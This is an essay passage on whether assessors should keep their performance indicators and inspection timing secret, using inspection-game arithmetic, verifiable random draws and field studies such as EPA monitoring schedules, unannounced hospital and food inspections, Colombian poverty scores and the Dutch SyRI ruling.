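Von Stengel's model also shows why the timing of disclosure matters. Suppose the assessor can inspect the office only once, in the first or second half of the year, and that managers lose as much by being caught as they gain from six months of undetected neglect. If they see the inspection happen in March, they can safely neglect their work from July to December. The assessor's best policy is then to inspect in the first half with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second half. Managers who do their work until the inspection is over can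 still neglect the second half undetected in one year out of three. If managers learn only the following January which half the assessor inspected, the assessor can give each half an even chance. Neglect in either half is then as likely to be caught as not, so on average managers gain nothing from it.

### Four indicators out of 20

Suppose the housing office neglects five of its 20 published indicators and the assessor draws four after the year ends. The office escapes detection only if all four come from the other 15. There are 1,365 ways to choose four indicators from 15 and 4,845 from 20, so the chance of escape is 1,365/4,845, or about 28 percent. If measurement is accurate, the assessor has about a 72 percent chance of detecting some of the neglect.

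Whether this is enough to deter the managers depends on the penalty. Say that neglecting an indicator saves effort worth £2,000 to them, so that neglecting five saves £10,000. If they pay a fine F whenever the assessor detects any neglect, their average gain from neglecting five is

10,000 − 0.718F

and this is negative when F is more than about £13,900. Avenhaus derives the same condition for states that might cheat on an arms control treaty. In that version, a state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is what it gains by cheating undetected and b is what it loses if caught. Here d is £10,000 and b is the fine minus the £10,000 that managers have already saved, which gives the same answer. Managers who dislike risk would need a somewhat smaller fine.

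A single fine has a serious weakness, however, because managers pay the same amount however much they neglect.

| Indicators neglected | Chance that none is drawn | Saving | Single fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 5 | 28% | £10,000 | £13,900 |
| 10 | 4% | £20,000 | £20,900 |
| 20 | 0% | £40,000 | £40,000 |

With a single fine of £14,000, managers lose on average by neglecting five indicators, but if they neglect all 20 they save £40,000 and come out £26,000 ahead. A separate fine for each neglected indicator in the draw would work better. Each indicator has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, so a fine of just over £10,000, five times the saving, makes it unprofitable to neglect any of them, however many others managers neglect. If the assessor drew ten indicators instead of four, the fine would only have to be just over twice the saving.

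Some indicators take more work to satisfy than others. Giving reasons for decisions may take a few hours a week, while ensuring that complaints end in a remedy may take most of the staff's time. Avenhaus notes that, in arms control, inspectors should concentrate where cheating is most profitable. If the largest acceptable fine is £10,000 and neglecting one indicator saves £5,000, that indicator needs at least a 50 percent chance of being drawn. The assessor can publish unequal odds as easily as equal ones.

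If measurement is inaccurate, deterrence requires larger fines, and some of them fall on offices that did nothing wrong. Suppose the assessor detects neglect in 80 percent of the neglected indicators that are drawn, but also mistakes 5 percent of the satisfied ones for neglected. The fine now has to exceed about £13,300, because neglecting an indicator raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points. An office that does everything right would still pay an average of almost £2,700 a year.

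Avenhaus found that false alarms also make it more important for the inspector to commit to a policy. If everyone complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and an inspector who was free to stop would stop. Full compliance is therefore possible only if the inspector announces the policy beforehand and sticks to it. Publishing the details after an inspection also makes deterrence easier and fairer, because the office can see the data and challenge a false alarm before being penalized.

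### What the list leaves out

If the office neglects the same five indicators for three years, its chance of escaping detection every year is only about 2 percent. But if none of the 20 indicators concerns damp, the office could ignore damp indefinitely without losing a point. Larger fines wouldn't help, and neither would drawing all 20 indicators every year.

The draw may even make damp worse, because managers who have to attend to 20 indicators have less time for anything else. Manheim gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, so science, art and physical education implicitly count for nothing. Even a rough measure of the missing subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them.

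The English star ratings had a similar problem. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high mortality, which it didn't try to conceal. Bevan and Hood point out that a failure like this wouldn't have damaged a hospital's star rating, because the ratings gave that kind of mortality too little weight. They think a visit might have revealed the problem, since staff were distressed about it. They also cite research on nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, where a member of staff almost always gave the inspectors a useful tip. They therefore recommend adding some random visits and face-to-face scrutiny to the statistics.

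If the list is published, managers can see that it is safe to ignore damp. If it were secret, they might fix some damp walls just in case. But the people affected can object to the omission only if they can see it, as with the suffrage figure that left out women.

The assessor could keep some of the advantage of secrecy by adding a fifth place to each assessment for a concern that isn't on the list. At the end of the year, the assessor would pick one complaint at random from those that fit none of the 20 indicators and examine how the office had handled problems of that kind. If half of these complaints were about damp, damp would have an even chance of being chosen. Managers would have fair notice because the criteria would be public, even though this indicator wasn't. But this method wouldn't help tenants who blame the damp on their own laundry and never complain, so the assessor would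 still need to make visits.

### Choosing measures after the fact

Picking a concern at the end of the year is a way of choosing the measure after people have acted, which Manheim calls post hoc specification. An assessor who notices an attempt to game one of the likely measures can ignore that measure or punish the attempt. For instance, an assessor who saw a suspicious number of response times just under eight minutes in an ambulance trust's records could discard the response times and use another measure. Manheim adds that the prospect of having a measure discarded can discourage people from gaming it.

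The obvious objection is favouritism. Suppose the housing office does well on ten of its 20 indicators and badly on the other ten. An assessor who can choose any four after seeing the results can give it a perfect score or a zero, and call either choice a matter of judgement. This can happen without corruption, because an assessor who already thinks the office is good may sincerely find the indicators that support this view more relevant.

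Manheim suggests several ways to limit the danger:

- The assessor may only include or exclude parts of a measure that was published in advance, or only change the weights.
- Participants know beforehand how the assessor will make the choice.
- Someone with no stake in the result makes it.
- A randomisation procedure fixed in advance replaces the choice altogether.

The last of these is by far the safest, because the others reduce discretion without removing it. An assessor who can exclude any 16 of the 20 indicators has as much power as one who can choose any four. I would allow discretion only to discard an indicator when there is evidence of gaming. The assessor should have to publish that evidence, and the replacement should come from another random draw.

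There is also an argument for keeping more discretion. *Commitment versus Flexibility* compares a police department that promises to investigate every theft equally with one that decides how hard to investigate after seeing how much was stolen. Taking more attracts no extra attention under the equal policy, but under the flexible one a thief has to consider how the police will respond to a larger theft. Similarly, if every indicator has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, managers who neglect one badly are no more likely to be examined on it than managers who neglect it slightly.

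The assessor can get most of this benefit from a published rule that makes the odds depend on what happened. For example, an indicator that attracted more than 20 complaints during the year could have double the usual chance of being drawn. Managers would then have a reason to limit the harm, and the assessor still couldn't choose which office to favour. But nobody can foresee every kind of serious harm, so the assessor also needs the power to investigate an emergency. Favouritism has less effect on the score if that investigation is kept separate from it.

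### Proving that nobody rigged the draw

An assessor can also cheat by only pretending to make a random draw. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post on the technology policy blog of Princeton's CITP, gives the example of an airport that searches 5 percent of passengers at random. A passenger who is told they were chosen at random has no obvious way to tell whether officials singled them out for some other reason.

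Publishing the program that makes the draw doesn't prove that the draw was fair. According to an article on an LSE blog, people trust lotteries partly because they can watch the balls come out of the machine. A computer may base its random choices on the time of day, network traffic or mouse movements, which nobody can reproduce later. Someone who reads the program can therefore confirm that it selects at random, but not that it produced this particular selection. An assessor could also run it repeatedly and keep the result they liked best. If an office does well on ten of 20 indicators, a fair draw of four will pick only from those ten about 4 percent of the time. An assessor who favors the office would need about 23 attempts on average to get such a draw, and a computer can make that many almost instantly.

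The simplest solution is to wait until the year is over and draw four numbered balls in front of managers and tenants. This works if the office already keeps the necessary records. But some indicators need data the assessor has to collect during the year, such as interviews with tenants soon after their complaints are closed. In that case, the assessor has to know the four indicators in January and keep them from the managers until the following January.

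A sealed commitment makes this possible. It is the digital equivalent of putting a number in an envelope and leaving the envelope where everyone can see it. The assessor first publishes a numbered list of all 4,845 possible sets of four indicators, and the draw then works like this:

1. The assessor picks a random secret number from 1 to 4,845, say 3,102, and adds a long string of random characters. The assessor puts both through a published formula called a cryptographic hash function, and publishes the output as the seal. Anyone who has the number and the string can recompute the seal, but in practice nobody can work backwards from it or find a different number and string that would produce it.
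2. Managers and tenants then draw another number from 1 to 4,845 in public, for instance with numbered balls. Suppose they get 2,950.
3. The assessor adds the two numbers, which gives 6,052, and subtracts 4,845 because the total is higher than that. The result is 1,207, so the assessor uses set 1,207 and tells nobody.
4. After the year ends, the assessor publishes 3,102 and the string. Anyone can check that they match the seal and then repeat the addition.

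The assessor can't steer this draw, because the secret number was fixed before the public one. Whatever the secret number is, a fair public draw makes every set equally likely. Managers can't predict the result either, because they know only the public number. There are just 4,845 possible secret numbers, so without the random characters, a manager could put every number through the formula and see which one produced the seal.

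Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a similar method for airport searches. The security agency commits to a secret value, someone rolls dice in public, and passengers can later check whether the agency selected them correctly. Anyone can verify a passenger's accusation that the agency cheated.

The 2016 article *Accountable Algorithms*, which shares its title with the Princeton post, says these methods protect "procedural regularity", meaning that officials make decisions under a rule they announced beforehand and apply consistently. It also shows how to redesign the diversity visa lottery, which chooses people who may apply to live in the United States. *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) uses a bug in the 2012 lottery to argue for random draws that outsiders can check.

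People also rig draws. According to Verdict, Eddie Tipton, the information security director of an American lottery association, tampered with the Hot Lotto random number generator to win the jackpot. Drawing balls in public would have made this much harder, because no one person would have controlled the result.

Even with a seal, an assessor who knows the four indicators in January can leak them, which is a good reason to draw them after the year ends whenever the data allow it. An assessor who dislikes the result can also claim to have lost the secret number, so the published rules should specify what happens if the seal is never opened. For instance, an independent body could make a new draw and investigate.

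More advanced techniques would let an assessor keep much more secret. Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An assessor could use them to prove that every housing office faced the same test without publishing it. This would rule out some kinds of favouritism, but tenants couldn't object that the test ignored damp, because they couldn't see it. The techniques are therefore a useful addition to published criteria and indicators, but a poor substitute for them.

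### Luck

Even people who accept that a draw was honest may think it unfair. Manheim warns that randomisation can seem unfair because it rewards people differently, or out of proportion to what matters. Randomisation also makes a scheme feel more complicated, which can weaken motivation.

Using the same four indicators for every office easily answers part of this objection. With separate draws, two offices that did identical work can get different scores. But one leak of a shared draw reveals the test for every office, so it is more important to draw after the year ends.

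Some luck remains even when offices share the same draw. Suppose one office neglects five indicators and another neglects only one, which isn't among those five. In about 7.5 percent of years, the draw will include the better office's failure and none of the worse office's five. The better office's managers will understandably be furious when their office is fined and the worse one gets a perfect score.

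Over many years the luck evens out. With a separate fine for each neglected indicator in the draw, the worse office pays five times as much on average. But this doesn't help a manager who loses a job after one bad draw, so an assessor should not dismiss anyone based on a single year's four indicators. A bad result could instead lead to an examination of all 20, which would expose the worse office's other failures if that office had the bad draw. Fines suit a random draw better than dismissal does because they can be small, repeated and refunded.

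If measurement is cheap, an assessor should eliminate luck by measuring all 20 indicators every year. When all 20 are published and measured, managers can't gain by guessing which ones will count, though they can still falsify data or game an individual indicator. The draw is mainly useful when thorough measurement is expensive. The assessor may then learn more from four careful investigations, with interviews and checked records, than from 20 figures the office supplies about itself.

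### Delay

Under this scheme, nobody can challenge the verdict until the year is over. A tenant whose flat has been cold since February may not want to wait until the following January to learn that heating was one of the four indicators. Manheim points out that delay also weakens feedback, since people learn less from a result that arrives long after they acted.

But tenants can object to the criteria, the indicators, the odds and the fines before the year begins, when objections can still change them. The secret draw delays only challenges to the verdict and to how the assessor applied the four indicators. To hear those challenges, the assessor can publish a provisional verdict with the data, allow two months for objections, and collect fines only after answering them.

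The assessor could also draw one indicator at the end of each quarter and publish the result straight away, so that the first results arrive nine months sooner. Each draw should include all 20 indicators, even those already drawn that year. Otherwise, if heating came up in March, managers could safely neglect it until December, just as they could relax after the year's only inspection. Allowing repeats only slightly lowers the chance that a given indicator comes up at least once in the year, from 20 percent to 18.5 percent.

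In most years, though, the assessor won't draw heating. The tenant in the cold flat therefore needs a complaints procedure and someone to appeal to, regardless of the draw.

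## Whether concealment reduces gaming in practice

Inspection games imply that people who can predict when an inspector will come will neglect their duties the rest of the time. This is difficult to test because researchers have to find out what happens while the inspector is away. Unannounced visits may give an assessor a truer picture of how a housing office normally works. They may also lead managers to treat tenants better all year, because a visit could come at any time. Most field studies measure only the first effect, which can occur without the second.

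### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The United States limits the amount of fine particles in the air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter permits and the federal government can block highway projects there. Many monitoring sites use filters that a technician has to collect by hand, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some of them measure only one day in six. For years it published the calendar in advance, so anyone could find out which days those sites would not be measuring.

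Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and detects particles by how they scatter and absorb sunlight, whether or not the monitor below is running. Because the six-day schedule falls on a different weekday each week, ordinary weekly patterns in traffic and industry can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

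Around sites on this schedule, the satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap didn't appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared once a site's monitor was no longer in use. The schedule therefore very likely caused the gap.

The gap varied widely. It was over 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. A gap of 7 percent could change whether a county is found to meet the limit. Suppose the monitor recorded an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, when the limit was 15, and the air was 7 percent dirtier on the five days out of every six when it was not recording. The true average would be about 15.3. This assumes that the gap lasted all year and that pollution at ground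 level followed the satellite's readings, which cover the whole column of air above a site.

Local governments, like factories, may have responded to the calendar, because they also suffer when a county fails. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to pollute less, and Zou found that across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, these warnings were 10 percent more likely on monitored days. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have many manufacturers of wood products, who often run their plants below full capacity and so may find it easier to change what they do from day to day.

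Pollution seems to have been lower on monitored days because cities and factories briefly cut it, not because they moved it to other days. If the calendar had been secret, they might have made these cuts more often, or given up because they couldn't afford to make them every day. The satellite data show that people exploit a published schedule, but not how they would respond to a secret one.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made a similar comparison for 2014 to 2020, using daily pollution estimates that combined satellite data, weather and monitor readings. Near sites that measured one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher when the monitor was off. Near sites that were supposed to measure every day, it was about 4 percent higher when the monitor was off. The result for sites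 that measured one day in six, the kind Zou studied, was inconclusive.

The 4 percent figure is hard to interpret. Daily sites have no scheduled days off for a factory to exploit, so they are offline only when something interrupts the measurements. The Inspector General suggested that local agencies could be scheduling maintenance for days when they expected bad air, but found no case of this. A fire or a power cut might also stop a monitor on a smoky day. When the Inspector General tested each site separately, 22 of 609 daily sites had significantly worse air when they were offline and 24 had significantly better air, which doesn't look like a general pattern of gaming.

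The evidence for intermittent sites is stronger. Of 423 such sites, 151 had significantly worse air when their monitors were off, and only 17 had significantly better air. But the 9 percent figure comes from a simple model whose only explanatory variable was whether the monitor was running, and the Inspector General didn't exclude wildfires and other unusual events. The Inspector General acknowledges that these weaknesses may have made the estimates less accurate.

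The Inspector General recommended restricting access to the schedule. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it didn't share, didn't support the findings, but it accepted the recommendation. It had already stopped posting the schedule publicly in December 2024. State, local and tribal agencies still receive it because their technicians need to know when to collect the filters. This keeps the schedule from factories, unless somebody leaks it, but not from local governments, which Zou found issued more warnings on monitored days.

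Hiding the monitoring schedule also does little good if people can see the results as they come in. In 2017 Texas gave a company pollution readings every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions to keep readings down at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

### Unannounced food inspections

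Finnish food inspectors announce only some of their visits. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared the grades from 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced routine inspections between 2016 and 2019. Plants got the top grade in 50.6 percent of announced inspections and 37.8 percent of unannounced ones. The grade "to be corrected", which means that a fault impairs food safety or misleads consumers, was about two and a half times as common in unannounced inspections.

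| Type of plant | Top grade, announced | Top grade, unannounced | To be corrected, announced | To be corrected, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 45.2% | 33.0% | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| Fish | 47.9% | 38.3% | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Dairy | 66.1% | 68.1% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Mixed | 38.5% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| All | 50.6% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 16.2% |

Dairies got the top grade slightly more often when inspections were unannounced. But only 91 dairy inspections were unannounced, and the more serious grade was still twice as common in those as in announced ones.

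The main problem with the comparison is that the unannounced visits were not chosen at random. Almost half were to meat plants, which generally do worse, and only 11 percent were to dairies. If the unannounced visits had gone to the same mix of plants as the announced ones, and the grades for each type had stayed the same, about 42 percent would have earned the top grade. The mix of plants therefore accounts for about a third of the gap in top grades. It matters less for the more serious grade, which would still have been given in nearly 15 percent of unannounced visits.

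Inspectors may also have made unannounced visits to the meat plants they trusted least. Kosola and colleagues reduced this problem by including only plants that had received one of the top two grades at their previous inspection, but an inspector can have doubts about a plant with a good grade. The researchers also couldn't test whether the difference was statistically significant, because the same plants appear in the data several times.

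The kinds of faults that inspectors found strongly suggest that plants used advance notice to tidy up. Serious faults in storage hygiene were 9.2 times as common in unannounced visits as in announced ones (5 percent against 0.6 percent), while serious faults in building maintenance were only 3.1 times as common. Staff can clean a storeroom the day before an inspection, but they can't replace a worn floor. If inspectors had only chosen worse plants for unannounced visits, faults that are hard to fix should have increased about as much as easy ones. Such selection may still explain part of the difference, because maintenance faults were also more common in unannounced visits.

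The amount of notice matters too. Kosola and colleagues cite research on food service businesses in which a day's notice affected the grades, while an hour's notice left too little time to correct faults. An hour did give managers time to make practical arrangements for the visit, so an assessor could give very short notice and keep most of the benefit of surprise.

### The Danish hospital trial

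The best-designed study of surprise inspections found no clear benefit. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of 23 Danish public hospitals. The researchers told every hospital when surveyors would meet with it to report their findings, and led it to expect an inspection in the two days before that meeting. Surveyors inspected 11 hospitals when expected and the other 12 about three months early.

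The surveyors made 16,202 assessments using 113 indicators. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5 percent of assessments when they knew the date and 96.0 percent when they didn't. The estimated advantage from knowing the date was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points worse to 2.5 points better. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise visits to double the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent, but the results make a difference that large very unlikely in these hospitals.

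But the hospitals had little reason to game the inspection, because the researchers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining about the time they spent preparing for inspections, so managers who knew the date may not have prepared. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals, and surprise had no preparation to prevent. Managers who could lose their jobs over an assessment would probably prepare more. Seven of the 30 invited hospitals also declined to take part, and compliance was so high that there were few faults to find.

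The difference from Finland may also be smaller than it looks. The Danish figure is an average over individual indicators, while a Finnish plant's overall grade is its worst grade on any item. Suppose an inspector checks 20 independent items. If each has a 0.4 percent chance of a serious fault, about 8 percent of visits will find at least one. If the chance rises by 0.6 points, to 1 percent, about 18 percent will. So if one serious fault is enough to fail an institution, a small difference per indicator can greatly change how many pass.

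### Australia and the United States

Since 1 July 2023, Australia has nevertheless required all public and private hospitals to accept short-notice assessments, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026). Supporters hope that these assessments will show what hospitals are normally like and save them months of preparation. Short notice should also make some tactics harder, such as scheduling the most compliant staff to work during the inspection. But assessors will still meet whoever happens to be on duty, and staff can still steer them away from problems.

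Australia adopted short-notice accreditation assessments without much evidence. Ehlers and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in two accreditation programmes, which indicated that more organisations would fall below the required standard if they had little notice. This suggests that short notice reveals more problems, but it doesn't show that patients become safer. Scanlan and colleagues are now studying two hospitals in Queensland, one with 331 beds and one with 36. They will compare safety figures for the 12 months before the first short-notice assessment with those for the six months after it. Both hospitals belong to the same health service and will go through the change, so it will be hard to separate the effect of short notice from that of anything else that happens at the same time.

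The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has inspected them without notice since 2006. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the weeks before and after. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks, a difference of about one death per 560 patients. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent during inspections.

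The number of admissions and the length of stay didn't change significantly, so hospitals probably weren't lowering mortality by turning people away. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the effect didn't seem related to the things inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers thought staff might simply be more careful when watched. If so, being observed can improve work that the assessor's criteria don't cover.

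It also means that the surprise ends when the inspectors arrive. From then on they are watching staff who know they are being inspected, even if nobody had time to prepare. If the chance of a visit had kept staff equally careful all year, mortality should have been no lower in inspection weeks. Unannounced inspections may still have made hospitals safer in the other weeks than announced ones would have, but we can't determine this by comparing weeks within the unannounced system.

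### Publishing what inspectors look for

The Dutch healthcare inspectorate usually makes unannounced visits but publishes frameworks that list the laws and professional standards it will apply. It hopes care providers will use them to improve even if no inspector ever comes. For *Publication of inspection frameworks* (2020), Weenink, Wallenburg and colleagues interviewed 39 people about three frameworks from 2017, covering nursing homes, X-rays at dental practices and infection prevention in hospitals.

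Publication did prompt some improvement that a secret standard couldn't have. According to an inspector, hospital microbiologists welcomed the infection framework because it put their subject at the top of management's agenda. Some nursing homes gave their framework to staff, who used it to discuss what good care involves.

Other providers paid little attention or took the framework too literally. Dentists rarely had time to look at the inspectorate's website, and they thought an inspection was unlikely because there were thousands of practices in the country. Nursing homes did expect a visit, but some seemed more concerned with looking good than with providing good care. An inspector said consultants were offering to make organisations "inspection-proof" and that some providers stopped thinking once they had ticked every item on a checklist.

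Weenink and colleagues are careful about how far these findings apply. They interviewed a small, deliberately varied group, and nobody measured patients' health before and after publication. The interviews are good evidence that openness can lead to both improvement and box-ticking, but they don't show which is more common. They also suggest that publishing a standard achieves little when people think they will never be inspected.

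The hospital framework was less open than the other two. It named the relevant guidelines and laws, but the inspectorate kept its detailed instrument private. In the housing office example, this would be like publishing the criteria and hiding the indicators. Weenink and colleagues didn't test whether this reduced gaming, but they found that quality officers in the sectors they studied read inspection reports on other organisations to learn how inspectors interpreted the standards. The officers found these reports more useful than the frameworks. Published reports can therefore gradually reveal what is in a private instrument.

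### Hiding the formula

The standards were largely public in the Finnish, Danish and American inspections, as was the EPA's limit on particles, but whether people knew the date varied. These studies therefore provide evidence about hiding when a test will happen, but very little about hiding what it measures. A food plant that doesn't know the date can still prepare by keeping its storeroom clean every day, but only because it knows that inspectors care about clean storerooms.

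The most direct evidence about hiding the contents of a test comes from an experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones. One message offered users up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from their behaviour that they had a high income. Other messages offered rewards for using a phone like an intelligent person. Everyone knew which trait the app was trying to detect, but the researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about the formula, so only some knew which behaviours counted and how much.

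When participants knew the formula, the accuracy of standard formulas fell by 23 percent on average, so secrecy did protect the measure. But the researchers also designed a formula that allowed for gaming in advance by relying less on behaviour that people could easily change. Disclosure reduced its accuracy by only about 8 percent, which means better design prevented about two thirds of the loss in accuracy without secrecy.

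The researchers had first paid people to change particular habits, to find out which were easiest to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. Texts were easier to change than calls, which cost more, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in length. The housing office's closing dates are like outgoing texts, because staff can produce as many as they want. A tenant's own report that the wall is dry is more like an incoming call, because it depends on somebody outside the office. An assessor who gave more weight to tenants' reports might not need to hide the weights.

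But the experiment leaves out the main benefit of disclosure. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so every change participants made in response to the formula was gaming. Some of the housing office's responses to a published indicator would be real improvements, such as giving tenants reasons for decisions. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation can be desirable, as when an exam leads students to study. The rewards were also small, and participants had much less time to work out a secret formula than an office that faces the same assessor every year. In the researchers' simulations, keeping a formula secret and updating it as people adapted could work badly, and sometimes never produced a stable formula.

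Some indicators are hard to hide because the assessor has to ask about them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people reported owning 16 percent fewer of them, apparently to look poorer. Even without a published formula, the question was enough to make people suspect that televisions counted against them.

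### What happened when Colombian officials got the formula

Colombia used a poverty score from 0 to 100 to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. In towns and cities, families with 47 points or fewer qualified. Municipal officials interviewed families about their homes, education and possessions, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records from 1994 to 2003 on about 18 million people.

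Officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. Far more families then scored just under the limit of 47 than just over it. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent scored below 47, and 91 percent had been interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating must have involved changing or inventing answers, which is much easier for someone who knows how many points each answer is worth.

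Camacho and Conover checked some innocent explanations for the break in the scores at 47. Separate household surveys, which nobody had a reason to falsify, showed no such break, so changes in the economy couldn't explain it. Officials hadn't simply become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, either. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were using the scores to win votes.

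This is good evidence that knowing the formula made cheating easier, but the formula's release wasn't the only change. At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and some mayors conducted more interviews around elections. People gradually learned that they needed a low score, which would have increased the pressure to cheat even if the formula had stayed secret. Secrecy also hadn't kept politics out of the system, because politicians could still choose when the interviews took place.

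The officials who learned the formula also collected and processed the answers, so the case doesn't show that the formula should have been hidden from everyone. The break at 47 tended to be smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive. An assessor in this position could hide the formula from officials, have somebody else collect the data, or make it easier for residents to spot false records.

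### When disclosure works better than secrecy

Tax offices usually hide how they choose whom to audit. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, attribute this to the "folk wisdom" that secrecy discourages evasion by people who are hard to monitor. Italy instead calculated a revenue threshold for each small firm and self-employed person, and told them they were less likely to be audited if they declared more than that amount.

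Many businesses gamed the rule by declaring just enough to reach the safe side of their threshold. But Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate, from over 26 million tax files, that disclosure raised declared revenues by 6.3 to 7.7 percent compared with keeping the thresholds secret. Suppose a shop takes €100,000 a year and would declare €60,000 under a secret rule. If it learns that its threshold is €75,000, it may declare that much to avoid an audit. It still hides €25,000, but the state can tax €15,000 more. Another shop that would have declared €90,000 may declare only €75,000. Disclosure raises total declared revenue only if the increases outweigh the cuts.

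Publishing a threshold can also help a tax office make better use of a small budget. Suppose the office can audit four of 100 shops, and a shop is honest only if its chance of an audit is at least 10 percent. If the office spreads its audits evenly, each shop has a 4 percent chance and none is deterred. If it announces that it will audit only shops that declare less than their threshold, and 80 shops respond by meeting theirs, the other 20 each face a 20 percent chance. The economist Edward Lazear, cited in the slides for Di Gregorio and Paradisi, makes a similar point that disclosure can help when monitors have little money.

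The Italian estimate depends on a model of what businesses would have done under secrecy, because the researchers didn't observe the same businesses under both rules. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, a later version of the work by Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, derives conditions under which a disclosed threshold can do better than a secret rule that gives everyone the same chance of an audit.

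Tax also differs from most moral indicators because the state wants people to declare more revenue and benefits even when a shop does so only to avoid an audit. The housing office's form letters, by contrast, give tenants nothing. Publishing a threshold is therefore safest when people can't practically reach it without doing some of what the assessor wants.

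## Whether people can accept and contest hidden criteria

Even when secrecy reduces gaming, the people a hidden test affects may have no way to find out whether they were treated fairly. Courts in several countries have had to decide how much an authority can hide from the people affected. Most of these disputes concern welfare, credit or jobs, where somebody can lose money or a career because of a score.

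### The Dutch fraud model

From 2014, Dutch law let the government use Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which linked official records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, education, debts and health insurance. A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Government analysts then reviewed the decoded records and chose whom to report as worth investigating.

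A risk report wasn't a finding of fraud, and officials couldn't penalise anyone based on it alone. But it could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it was there.

The government published the categories of data, but not the indicators, the model or the data it used in each project. It gave only a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly within a year. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the state said it kept this information secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct.

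A coalition of civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court accepted the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and it agreed that the state should use new technology to fight fraud. It did not say that the state was wrong to worry about gaming. It called the secrecy a deliberate choice and examined its consequences.

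As a result, the state couldn't prove its defence that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and didn't learn by itself. It had given the judges no way to check this. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when they couldn't find out what had produced it.

The court was also concerned about discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the model would make links based on bias, for instance against poorer people or immigrants. The court didn't find that this had happened, but nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards against it worked.

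This ruling limits the earlier argument that an assessor can fairly hide a threshold that only triggers an investigation, such as the number of deaths that might have exposed Harold Shipman. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. Hiding the threshold may still be justified, but the assessor can't assume that singling someone out is harmless.

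### Safeguards in place of disclosure

The Hague court didn't require the state to publish its fraud indicators, and it refused the claimants' request for the models from two projects. It said that a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests, and that the state didn't have to disclose the model just because the law was invalid. The court objected that the law offered neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight".

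The court never listed the safeguards that would have been enough, but its criticisms suggest several. Before a project began, each participating body checked only whether its own data were necessary. No independent reviewer examined the combined data to judge whether the project as a whole was proportionate. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from bodies that wanted to catch fraud. The data protection authority could monitor the system only generally and after the fact. The state also hadn't done a privacy assessment for each project, although there had been only five since the law took effect.

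An independent review before each project and notice afterwards to the people reported would have addressed many of these criticisms. The court might still have ruled against SyRI, because it weighed the defects together and thought the law let the state use too much data.

### Explaining a score without the formula

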